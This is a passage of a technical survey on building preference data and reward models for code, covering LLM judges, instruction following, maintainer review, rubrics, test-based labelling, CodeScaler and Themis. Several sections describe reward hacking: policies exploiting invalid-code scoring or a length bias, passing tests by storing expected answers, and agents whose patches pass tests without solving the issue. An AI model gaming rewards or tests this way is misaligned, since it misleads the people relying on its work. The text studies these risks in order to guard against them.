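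The rubric items show which qualities correlate with a choice, but not which ones caused it. GPT-5.1 may also score clarity differently than users would. Its scores were similar when the researchers repeated the scoring (a correlation of 0.91), but that consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

For the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only votes for the second (bottom) completion, since users may accept the first without reading the other. This probably removes many careless votes, but only 14% of votes in the original Copilot Arena data went to the bottom completion, so the remaining pairs may contain unusually large differences or obvious faults in the first completion. Showing the judges both orders at least prevents them from scoring well by always choosing the second answer.

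Several judges also had context windows too short for the longer files, so the researchers had to truncate the input. Skywork Critic chose correctly and consistently in 49% of completion pairs that fitted its window and in 32% of those that didn't. Long files may be harder to judge anyway, so truncation may not explain the whole difference. Even when they saw the full input, most of these judges did worse than the best model.

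### Requirements written as instructions

Users can put some otherwise hidden requirements into written instructions. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such instructions. The paper first circulated in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, named after the informal "vibe check" by which users decide whether code feels right.

The researchers started from more than 800 rules in Ruff, a linter for Python, and reduced them to 30 instructions, adding some about documentation outside the code. One instruction limits line length, another limits the number of branches in a function, and a third requires a particular documentation format. Every instruction has an automatic pass-or-fail check. The researchers dropped instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time with no drop in the number of problems it solved, so the remaining ones are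 harder to follow than a typical style guide.

A language model then chose five relevant, compatible instructions for each of 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. With the five instructions added, 31 models solved an average of 5.85% fewer practical tasks and 6.61% fewer contest problems. These are relative losses, so a model that solved 50% of the practical tasks without the instructions would solve about 47% with them. But Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more of the practical tasks with all five instructions in the prompt than without them.

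When the prompt contained all five instructions, even the best model followed all of them on only 46.75% of the practical tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems. Giving the instructions one at a time, as requests to revise an existing program, usually improved compliance but broke more working code, raising the average loss of correctness on the practical tasks to 9.31%. Preference labels based only on compliance could therefore teach a model to break working programs.

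Zhong and colleagues also asked which measurements best predict a model's rating on the coding leaderboard of LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, which rests on more than 800,000 votes. They combined two scores:

composite = α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (problems solved)

On both benchmarks, a mixture of the correctness and instruction-following scores tracked the ratings better than either score alone. For the practical tasks, the best weight α was 0.4 for matching the ratings themselves and 0.7 for matching only the models' rank order. Used alone, instruction following predicted the rank order better on practical tasks, and correctness predicted it better on contest problems.

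This doesn't show that voters check line lengths. They never saw the 30 instructions, and a model that follows the instructions well may be better in other ways that voters notice. The researchers also chose the best α using the same ratings they were trying to predict, so a mixture could never do worse than the better of its two parts. A stronger test would choose α using the ratings of some models and then predict the ratings of others.

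The experiment also covers only requirements that someone has stated and a program can check. Somebody at the shop could state the cents rule as an instruction and add a test that rejects fractional amounts, but they would first have to realise that the code model needed to be given the rule.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A project's maintainers know many of its unwritten rules, so their decisions are some of the best available labels for context-specific requirements. METR's study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. METR also divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human-written patches. On this scale, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

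The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. They accepted hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the failures had shifted from failing tests to poor code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models, a difference that would not have been visible from test results alone.

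Maintainers also reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of them. In these projects, failing the tests was therefore a fairly reliable reason to label a patch "rejected", much more reliable than passing them was as a reason to label it "chosen".

A merge decision also doesn't show how close a patch came to being accepted. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches, including the ones they rejected, as 90% of the way to being ready. Many disagreements were apparently about the last few details. The reviews also differed from everyday practice, because the maintainers had no automatic checks and METR told them to ignore missing tests. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards.

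### Does more context close the gap?

A judge that can read the whole repository could infer the cents rule from the other functions, which all round amounts of money. But it would miss a rule that the shop's developers had agreed on in a meeting and not yet applied anywhere.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of repository access. An AI agent explores the repository and writes a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for fixing a specific issue. A judge reads each patch and marks which criteria it meets, without running any code. The researchers had two models write 16 patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and used several methods to choose the best one. The table shows the percentage of issues for which the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

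| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric written from the issue alone | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Rubric written from the issue and repository | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Reading the repository before writing the rubric added 4.0 points (20 more issues out of 500) for one model and 1.4 points (7 more issues) for the other. For Qwen3-32B, a rubric written without the repository was no better than none, so the benefit came from the context. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, most of the benefit came from having a rubric at all. Both methods scored more than 10 points below a perfect choice.

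Repository access makes criteria more specific, which can make them too strict. For one issue, the rubric written without the repository required changes to the code that handles relational operators. The rubric written with it required a particular new method in a particular class, although another fix might work equally well. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine cases where a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. It classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful.

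Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (November 2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to avoid overly strict criteria by telling the agent to write only criteria that any correct patch could meet. They tested the rubrics on 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems. When one patch for an issue passed the tests and another failed, the rubric scored the passing patch higher 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half. The median cost was 25 cents per rubric and half a cent per patch.

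The criteria still favoured patches that resembled the project's own fix. The rubric ranked a passing patch above a failing one 87.2% of the time if the passing patch resembled that fix, but only 76.3% of the time if it didn't. Writing a new rubric for the same issue changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale. Scores from different rubrics therefore aren't directly comparable, and a preference between two similar patches may depend on which rubric the agent wrote.

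Both rubric studies use test results as their main standard, so they can't show whether a judge with repository access would agree with maintainers about what the tests miss. Some criteria in Gerek and colleagues' rubrics concern unrelated edits, weakened tests and unnecessary dependencies, which a maintainer would probably care about. On their own, these criteria ranked the passing patch higher only 58.3% of the time. A patch can be tidy without fixing the issue, so the criteria can still be useful, but a developer who tuned a rubric only to predict test results might remove them.

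*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses maintainers' decisions as the standard. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Its reviewers also consider whether a contribution has suitable names, belongs in the right file and is general enough to reuse. The paper uses 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which had passed the automatic build checks. The project accepted some of these versions, and the rest were later revised or never merged.

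The models received context in three stages. The first included the change, the surrounding file and short summaries of Mathlib's guidelines. The second added diagnostics on matters such as style, imports and the placement of definitions, and the third added the contributor's title and description. The table shows how often each of two models scored the accepted version higher than an earlier version of the same change, counting ties as half.

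| Model | File and guidelines | With diagnostics | With stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 38.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.1% |

More context raised the DeepSeek model's performance only to chance. Xie and colleagues also tested coding agents that could search the whole library, using 500 accepted versions and 500 others. With all the context, Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but marked only 12% of the others as not ready. The diagnostics and the stated purpose didn't improve its results. Claude Code ranked the versions somewhat better but failed to return a usable answer in nearly half of the cases.

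These results are strong evidence that access to context doesn't by itself make a model judge like a maintainer, but weaker evidence about what the best current models could do. The pairwise test used small models because the agents' sample contained too few pairs. The labels are also imperfect, since a contributor may revise a version that was already acceptable. No Mathlib reviewer judged the same material under the same conditions, so we don't know how many of the decisions an expert could have predicted without the discussion that accompanied each change.

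## Using test results to label pairs and check preferences

A computer can quickly check whether a function returns the right average for a list of orders, so developers can use tests to label pairs that people and judge models often get wrong. These labels mostly cover functional correctness, and they are only as accurate as the tests.

### From sampled programs to preference pairs

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, describe a typical procedure, which needs no human labels and no human-written tests:

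1. GPT-4 reads a programming request and writes a reference solution and several tests.
2. The researchers run the tests on the reference solution and keep them only if it passes.
3. The code model in training writes 20 or 50 programs for the request.
4. The researchers discard programs that don't run. A program that passes every test can be "chosen", and one that fails any test can be "rejected".
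5. They drop requests with no passing program, pair the remaining programs at random, and train with DPO. They also try KTO, which needs no pairs.

The check in step 2 removed 36% to 58% of GPT-4's attempts, depending on the source of the requests. It can't catch a misunderstanding that the solution and the tests share. If GPT-4 mistakenly writes a solution that raises an error for an empty order list and a test that requires that error, the solution passes, and the test then rejects program B for returning 0.

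The choice of rejected programs matters as much as the choice of passing ones. When the researchers used only programs that didn't run as rejected examples, the results were usually worse, and some models ended up below their starting level. Creating rejected examples by planting errors in passing programs, such as swapping two arguments or shifting a loop by one, lowered the average score of all four models they tested. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 71.8% to 69.4% with planted errors, but rose to 76.2% when its own failing programs were the rejected examples. A planted error shows exactly what is wrong, but it may be one that the model would rarely make.

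### Who writes the tests and who checks them

Programming contests supply some of the best tests, because organisers need them to separate good entries from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on test results from three collections of problems. The model averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems whose official solutions pass at least five tests each. It averaged 35.4% with rStar-Coder and 33.5% with KodCode, where models wrote the tests. The collections also contain different problems, so test quality may not explain the whole gap.

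Generated tests often leave out the hardest inputs. One rStar-Coder problem is to count the ways to plant a flowerbed for any n from 3 to 30, but its tests stop at n = 9. The collection includes a set of tests only if most of 16 model-written solutions agree on the answers, which probably removed the larger inputs. Zhu and colleagues wrote a brute-force program that passes every test but would need trillions of times as many steps for n = 30 as for n = 9.

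Several methods try to get reliable pairs from unreliable tests.

| Method | Who writes the tests | How it handles bad tests | How it forms a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM | GPT-4 | Drops tests that GPT-4's own solution fails | One program passes all tests, the other fails at least one |
| AceCoder | GPT-4o mini | Drops tests that a stronger coding model's solution fails | One program passes many more tests than the other |
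| CodeDPO | The model that writes the programs | Gives more weight to tests that credible programs pass | One program has a higher score than the other |
| DSTC | The model in training | Selects a hard test and an easy one | A program with a test it passes, and a program with a test it fails |

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with about 18 tests for each of 124,006 requests. They deleted the tests that the stronger model failed, then the requests with fewer than five tests left, which left 87,149 requests. Reward models trained on the filtered data were better at picking the best of 16 programs. With programs by Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 45.2% to 47.7%. But the filter also deletes a correct test if the stronger model gets that case wrong, so it tends to remove hard cases.

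In AceCoder, the chosen program must pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the rejected one by more than 40 percentage points. The rejected program must pass at least one test, since a score of zero often comes from a small syntax error or a missing package. Suppose the order-value function has ten tests, one of which uses an empty list, as for a new customer. Program A crashes on that test but passes the other nine, and program B passes all ten. Their scores are too close to form a pair, but A can still be chosen over a third program that passes four tests, even though A crashes for new customers.

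Zhu and colleagues compared a similar rule with a strict one in which the chosen program must pass every test. The reward model trained on strict pairs led to a slightly better policy, with an average score of 38.6% compared with 37.9%. They attribute the difference to errors hidden in programs that pass only most of the tests. However, the evidence against the looser rule is weak, because it did better on two contest benchmarks and its lower average was due to one set of basic problems.

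### Programs and tests that rank each other

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, use no reference solution. A model writes 15 programs and a set of tests for each request, and the researchers run every program on every test. Each program and each test starts with a score of 1, which they update ten times:

new program score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (total score of the tests it passes)

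new test score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (total score of the programs that pass it)

The constant d, set to 0.85, controls how fast the scores change. Suppose program C wrongly returns the total instead of the average, and one of the three tests is also wrong.

| Program | Three orders of 1000 give 1000 | An empty list gives 0 | Three orders of 1000 give 3000 (wrong test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail |
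| B | pass | pass | fail |
| C | fail | pass | pass |

B and C each pass two tests, so counting passes can't separate them. With d set to 0.5 for simplicity, two updates give A a score of 1.25, B 2.25 and C 2.00. B scores higher than C because two programs pass each test that B passes, while only C passes the wrong test.

On HumanEval, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' true accuracy, compared with 0.77 for counting passes and 0.61 for requiring a program to pass every generated test. Training on the resulting pairs raised a small DeepSeek-Coder model from 31.5% to 42.1%, compared with 37.2% for pairs based on counting passes.

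The method rewards agreement, which isn't always a sign of correctness. If most of the 15 programs crash on an empty list and several tests pass only programs that crash, those tests gain weight and B scores lower. Such shared mistakes are likely when one model writes both the programs and the tests.

### Training on a program together with a test

The method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, relies entirely on the model in training. It writes several programs and tests for each request, and the researchers run all the combinations. They then make four selections:

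- The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
- The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
- The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
- The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail this easy test.

Each program in the training data is accompanied by its test, which follows a sentence saying that the code should satisfy it. The label is therefore accurate about whether the program passes that test, even if the test itself is wrong. However, the model may partly learn to match programs with tests instead of learning to solve the request.

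DSTC mainly kept training from making the model worse. Ordinary KTO on self-generated data lowered StarCoder2-15B's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 62.8%, while KTO with DSTC raised it to 73.8%. With DPO, the scores were 70.1% without DSTC and 74.4% with it. On the basic problems in MBPP, however, ordinary DPO did slightly better than DPO with DSTC (76.9% versus 76.4%).

### What test errors do to the labels

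Suppose 20% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, 5% of those that fail are right, and the two kinds of error are independent. Pairing a passing program with a failing one then has four possible results.

| Passing program | Failing program | Share of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | Correct order |
| Wrong | Right | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% | Reversed |
| Right | Right | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | No difference in correctness |
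| Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% | No difference in correctness |

Correct labels outnumber reversed ones by 76 to 1. The larger problem is the 23% of pairs in which both programs are right or both are wrong.

When both programs in a pair are wrong, the chosen one may still be closer to a solution. If one program fails only on an empty list and the other always crashes, the model learns something useful from a preference for the first. But it also learns from the same pair that a program is good if it handles the inputs that test authors usually think of.

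When both programs in a pair are correct, a faulty test caused the difference in their results. The test might expect a rounded average or a particular error message that the request never mentioned. If such expectations vary at random, their effects largely cancel out over many pairs. But if the model that wrote the tests makes the same assumption every time, the policy can learn to treat it as part of correctness.

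Training on pairs without a consistent difference in correctness can make a model worse. In CodeDPO, Zhang and colleagues trained the small DeepSeek-Coder model on pairs whose chosen and rejected programs they picked at random, and its HumanEval score fell from 31.5% to 21.3%. None of those labels depended on test results, so a dataset in which only 23% of pairs are uninformative should do less damage.

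Real test errors aren't independent. Liu and colleagues checked their DSTC pairs with tests from a much larger model. The chosen program passed in 51.9% of pairs and the rejected one in 16.7%. In 36.9% of pairs the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed, so both passed in 15.0%, both failed in 46.4%, and the order was reversed in 1.7%. If the errors had been independent, 43% of pairs would have had the correct order and 8% the reversed one. Both programs tend to be right when the request is easy and wrong when it is hard, so fewer labels are reversed but many more pairs show no difference. A simpler selection method put only 26.2% of pairs in the correct order.

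The assumption that 20% of passing programs are wrong is not extreme. In the study of function-level labels described earlier, Nechnech and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on 6,573 programs it had written. Of these, 1,428 passed the original tests but contained at least one function that failed its function-level tests. They make up at least 22% of the passing programs, though some of the faulty functions may never receive the inputs on which they fail.

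The researchers also measured how well their generated function tests detect faults. They altered the behaviour of functions known to be correct, and the tests rejected 92.6% of the altered versions. Developers can run this check before labelling pairs, but the faults that models produce may be harder to detect than planted ones.

### A reward model trained on pairs from reinforcement learning

Test results can also label the pairs used to train a reward model, which then scores new programs without running them. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from CodeScaler, which Zhu and colleagues released in February 2026. They first trained Qwen3-8B on DeepCoder for 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and their quality rose from poor to good as training progressed. The researchers discarded the programs from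 the first 100 steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest, each matching a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one.

They also added pairs, equal to about 30% of the data, in which the rejected program solves a different problem. These pairs train the reward model to check whether a program fits the request, so that a policy can't get a high score with good but irrelevant code.

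A test run gives no credit to code that doesn't compile, but a reward model reads text and may score broken code highly if it looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues therefore use two safeguards when CodeScaler scores programs during training:

- Code extraction: The response must contain exactly one code block, and a parser must accept its syntax. Otherwise the program counts as empty.
- Reward shaping: A valid program with a raw score r gets a reward of ln(1 + e^r), which is always above 0. An invalid one gets 0.

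Without the shaping, a valid program with a raw score of −2 would get a lower reward than an invalid program, which gets 0, so the policy could increase its reward by writing no usable code. The shaping raises the valid program's reward to 0.13. It barely changes high scores, so a raw score of 10 still gives a reward of about 10.

The researchers then trained new policies with either test results or CodeScaler as the reward. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

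| Reward on DeepCoder problems | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Test results | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCoder reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler beat test results by 1.55 points with the smaller policy and by 4.23 points with the larger one. On problems from KodCode and rStar-Coder, it led by 0.64 to 2.18 points.

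A reward model can beat the tests that labelled its training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to its finer scores. Their reinforcement learning method compares each program with the average of its group of eight, so if the reward is just pass or fail, a group in which every program fails provides no training signal. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time produces such a group 43% of the time (0.9^8). The reward model, CodeScaler, can still rank the eight failures. It also had an advantage because it had already learned from a complete training run on the same problems.

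CodeScaler can also score programs for problems that have no tests. When the researchers added 20,000 such problems to the training set, the smaller policy's average rose to 39.60%. They report a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model, but the average is only about one point higher than with the original 24,000 problems.

### Why earlier reward models failed in this role

Training with either the general-purpose Skywork reward model or AceCoder's reward model produced weaker policies than training with test results. On the larger problem set, training with the Skywork model collapsed as the policy's responses grew longer and their scores fell sharply. Training with AceCoder's model stayed stable, but the policy gradually got worse.

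Poor handling of invalid code explains part of this. When Zhu and colleagues added their code extraction and reward shaping to the Skywork model, the smaller policy's average rose from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing the Skywork model with CodeScaler, a version of Skywork trained further on their pairs, raised it to 38.6%. The new pairs therefore improved the average more than code extraction and reward shaping did.

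Zeng and colleagues had similar trouble with AceCoder. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without any prior instruction training, raised its average score from 44.4% to 52.3% with test results as the reward, but only to 49.1% with their reward model. Training with the reward model raised the HumanEval score a lot but lowered scores on most of the harder benchmarks. They suspect reward hacking but didn't examine the programs to confirm it. With one of the two instruction-trained policies, the reward model did slightly better than tests.

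CodeScaler also has a bias towards longer programs that a policy could learn to exploit. Zhu and colleagues found that in groups where the top-scoring program was wrong, that program was 28% longer than correct top-scoring programs. In one problem, CodeScaler gave a short correct program 3.97 points and a wrong program more than twice as long 7.53 points. However, when the researchers extended training from 250 to 650 steps, the reward and the share of correct programs kept rising together, so they saw no reward hacking in that run.

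### Three ways to combine tests and preferences

Suppose a model of programmers' preferences gives the neat program A a score of 0.9 and program B a score of 0.4, while a separate reward model for correctness gives A 0.3 and B 0.8 because A doesn't check for an empty list. There are nine tests, or ten if one uses an empty list.

A weighted sum combines the test result with the preference score. If the test result is the share of tests passed and the weights are equal, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90 and B gets 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, so A wins even though it crashes. The tests would need more than 83% of the weight for B to win. If a program gets test credit only for passing every test, A falls to 0.45 and B wins at equal weights.

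A gate lets preferences rank only the programs that pass every test. A fails the empty-list test, so its neatness no longer counts.

Hybrid selection uses tests and a learned correctness score to choose among candidate programs. One version keeps those that pass the most tests and then picks the one with the highest learned score.

| Method | Tests include an empty list | Tests leave it out |
|---|---|---|
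| Weighted sum, share of tests passed | A | A |
| Weighted sum, all tests or nothing | B | A |
| Gate | B | A |
| Hybrid selection | B | B |

A test gate rejects only the failures its tests cover. If the tests omit the empty-list case, both programs pass, and the preference for neat code selects A, which crashes on an empty list. Hybrid selection avoids this only because the correctness model detected the missing check. If it hadn't, A could still have been selected.

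Developers can also use tests to check preference labels from people or judge models. If an annotator preferred program A but only program B passes the tests, developers can discard the pair or send it back for review. Reversing the label automatically is riskier because the tests may be wrong. If both pass, the label stands, and its meaning is clearer because the tests found no difference in correctness.

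### Hybrids on repository tasks

Shum and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train agents that fix issues in software projects, with a reward that combines test results and a learned score. Their reward model, SWE-RM, estimates the probability s that an attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 + s if the tests show that the agent fixed the issue, −0.5 + s if the agent never finished, and s otherwise.

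Since s lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt never gets less than a failing one. Unlike a gate, the formula also ranks the failing attempts. If A and B were two attempts at one issue, A would get 0.3 and B 1.8. The formula works well when s measures the same thing as the tests. If s measured style instead, the policy could trade correctness for neatness, as described earlier.

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the hybrid reward scored 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The policies also differed on four other benchmarks, shown here in percent.

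| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid was best on all four. SWE-RM alone led to faster progress early in training but weaker results later, probably because nothing corrected its mistakes. The last row shows how much a poorly calibrated reward model can worsen results.

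SWE-RM can also pick the best of several finished attempts. When it chose from 32, Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.0% to 74.6%, while two methods based on running tests reached 65.0% and 67.6%. One of those methods is half of a hybrid called DeepSWE. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with each half separately but not with the full hybrid, so we can't tell whether SWE-RM beats it.

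Reward models also need a long context window to score repository work. A model with a 32,000-token window could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and covering more than 99% took a 128,000-token window.

### What tests cannot supply

Tests can't reward behaviour that nobody thought to check. A policy could pass a fixed set of tests for the order-value function by storing the expected answers and returning them for those inputs. Programs can also pass by accident or by solving only the common cases. METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches because they didn't solve the problem, which suggests today's agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task. Training on test results rewards such a patch as much as a real fix.

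For repository tasks, Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the issue. A correct patch can then fail because it names a function differently from the project's own fix.

Much code doesn't run in isolation. A reward model trained on runnable programs can still score such code, but developers have no test results to check its scores against. CodeScaler's results come mostly from self-contained contest problems, so they don't show whether it would work on a function that needs a shop's database.

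Running a program reveals some non-functional qualities, notably speed. CodeDPO includes 21,000 pairs in which the chosen program is faster, with speed measured only on tests that the most credible program passes. After training on these and the correctness pairs, models wrote code that ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as their earlier code on problems they could solve both before and after training.

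Passing a test is very weak evidence of most other qualities. Replacing each variable name in program A with a different letter wouldn't change any test result. A test can expose a security hole only if someone writes the attack into it. For future versions of CodeDPO, Zhang and colleagues suggest using judge models to assess readability and code scanners to assess security.

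## Learning from code history and stated criteria

Suppose a developer at the online shop renames `o` to `orders` in program B and adds a line of documentation. No test result changes, so tests can't show which version is better. But the project's history now contains the old and new versions of the function, and usually a message explaining the change. Researchers use these saved changes, called commits, to build preference pairs for qualities that tests miss. They also have one model revise another model's code. In both cases they can record the criterion behind each revision, such as readability.

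### From a commit to a preference pair

Liu and colleagues, who built CodePrefBench, also trained their own judge models in a project called CodeFavor. One of its two data sources, Commit-Instruct, starts with a commit's message and the code before and after the change. Llama-3-70B processes each commit in three steps:

1. It explains what changed and why.
2. It uses the explanation to decide whether the change is meaningful, and drops the commit if it isn't.
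3. It writes a request that both versions answer, rewrites the two versions to bring out the difference, and names the criterion on which the newer one is better.

A model rewrites the newer version of the code, and the result becomes the chosen program. The filter removed only 8.1% of the 22,469 Python commits, leaving 20,641 pairs, so the labels depend heavily on the assumption that developers change code for the better. The judge also learns from the model's rewrites instead of the developers' own code, and the procedure doesn't run the rewrites to check them.

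### From a draft to a revision

CodeFavor's other source, Critic-Evol, builds pairs from model-written code, so it needs no project history. A small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote a draft for each of 50,661 programming requests. The critic, Llama-3-70B, reviewed the drafts and accepted 17.9% of them. For each of the rest, it described the problem, named a criterion and wrote a better version. This produced 41,595 pairs, with the revision as the chosen program in each.

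The trained judge scored highest when the critic was stronger than the model that wrote the drafts. With Llama-3-70B reviewing drafts by Llama-3-8B, a judge trained on the resulting pairs averaged 75.3% on correctness, efficiency and security in CodePrefBench. The average fell to 68.2% when Llama-3-8B reviewed its own drafts, of which it accepted 27.2%, and to 73.4% when Llama-3-70B reviewed its own, of which it accepted 21.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance rates under self-review to models favouring their own code, although the larger model's drafts may also have needed less revision.

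Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler rule in *CodePMP*. A model described code from GitHub, and two other models wrote programs from each description. The researchers always labelled the program from the model with 6.7 billion parameters "chosen" and the one from the model with 1.3 billion "rejected". This produced millions of pairs without any check that the larger model's program was better. They used the pairs to prepare reward models for mathematics and logic, and a small reward model's accuracy on mathematical solutions rose from 72.3% to 81.9%. They didn't test whether the pairs taught anything about code quality.

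### What CodeFavor's judges learned

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four small models on CodePrefBench before and after CodeFavor training. These are the versions that write out their reasons.

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51.4 → 58.8 | 69.7 → 77.8 | 82.9 → 96.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 → 57.0 | 75.1 → 78.7 | 52.7 → 96.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.5 → 58.2 | 71.9 → 75.0 | 90.3 → 98.6 |
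| Mistral-7B | 48.5 → 57.1 | 66.6 → 77.3 | 78.5 → 90.3 |

Liu and colleagues report relative gains of up to 28.8%. The largest was for Gemma, whose average rose by 17.3 points, 14.6 of them from security. Gemma had left most of the security pairs undecided before training, so much of its gain may come from learning to choose an answer.

All four models scored below 60% on correctness, compared with 84.9% for the developers. Judges trained only on Critic-Evol pairs beat those trained only on commits in all eight matched comparisons on correctness, although the Critic-Evol judges had twice as many pairs. The commit-trained judges that wrote out their reasons scored between 48.0% and 51.8%, about the same as guessing.

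### Naming the quality to judge

If one program is more readable and another is more correct, which is better depends on the criterion. A criterion prompt specifies which quality the judge or reward model should score. It supplies some of the hidden context described earlier.

When Liu and colleagues left the criterion blank, average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.6% for a judge built on Mistral Nemo and from 73.5% to 63.2% for one built on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on security fell most, from 95.2% to 82.6% for the Nemo judge and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the 7B judge. Replacing the specific criterion with a general one lowered average accuracy by less than two points. The judges had always seen a criterion during training, so part of the drop with a blank criterion may reflect unfamiliar input.

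### How Themis finds single-purpose changes

The Themis project applied the same idea on a larger scale. Paul and colleagues mined training pairs with the filtering steps they had used for their benchmark, described earlier. They started with about 28 million single-file GitHub commits, roughly 3 million of which belonged to changes that projects had merged. To train the classifiers, they searched for examples of each criterion with terms such as "memory leak", "sql injection" and "dead code".

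The language models that checked each change rated it from 1 to 5 and were told that the commit message might not match the code. A high rating required a clear improvement on the criterion with few unrelated edits. The researchers kept only changes on which the models agreed. The model that wrote the requests imitated styles such as search queries or Stack Overflow questions.

Commits supplied 126,586 of the roughly 354,000 pairs in the training set, or a little over a third. The table lists the largest sources.

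| Source | Pairs | Chosen program | Rejected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits | 126,586 | Newer version | Older version |
| Code search data | 77,153 | Code that answers the query | Similar code that doesn't |
| Instruction data | 54,969 | Original answer | The same answer with bugs added by a model |
| Security repairs | 37,690 | Repaired code | Vulnerable code |
| Two collections of contest solutions | 38,603 | At least five times as efficient | Slower, or uses more memory |

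### The training objective

Paul and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used more than 110,000 preference pairs, most of them general, to teach notions such as relevance and helpfulness, and the second used the code pairs. In the training data, 65% of the examples came with a prompt naming one criterion, 20% with a prompt listing all the criteria, and 15% with no prompt.

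Both stages use the same loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ × log p(chosen) + μ × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. Each score r depends on the criterion prompt, the request and the program.

In the second term, p(chosen) is the probability that the model would write the chosen program, so this term keeps the reward model able to generate good code. This is meant to stop it from relying on narrow cues that happen to separate the training pairs. CodePMP combined the same two terms. Yu and colleagues tested a small reward model by having it choose among 256 solutions to hard mathematics problems. It chose correctly 41.0% of the time after training with both terms and 36.2% after training with the ranking term alone.

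The third term keeps the scores close to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for scores of 101 and 100 as for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the squared sum is 40,401 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The term pulls a pair of excellent programs and a pair of broken ones towards the same midpoint, so a score of zero doesn't mark acceptable quality. Paul and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, which would reward large scores, but they describe it as a regulariser, which only fits the version above. Larger values of μ left too little variation in the scores and lowered accuracy.

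Removing the second and third terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%. Also removing the first training stage lowered it to 85.1%.

### How far one quality carries over to another

Paul and colleagues retrained the same model on different parts of the data to find out how the criteria affect one another. The table shows percent accuracy on their benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench.

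| Training data | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with criterion prompts | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| All pairs, no criterion prompts | 90.6 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 91.9 |
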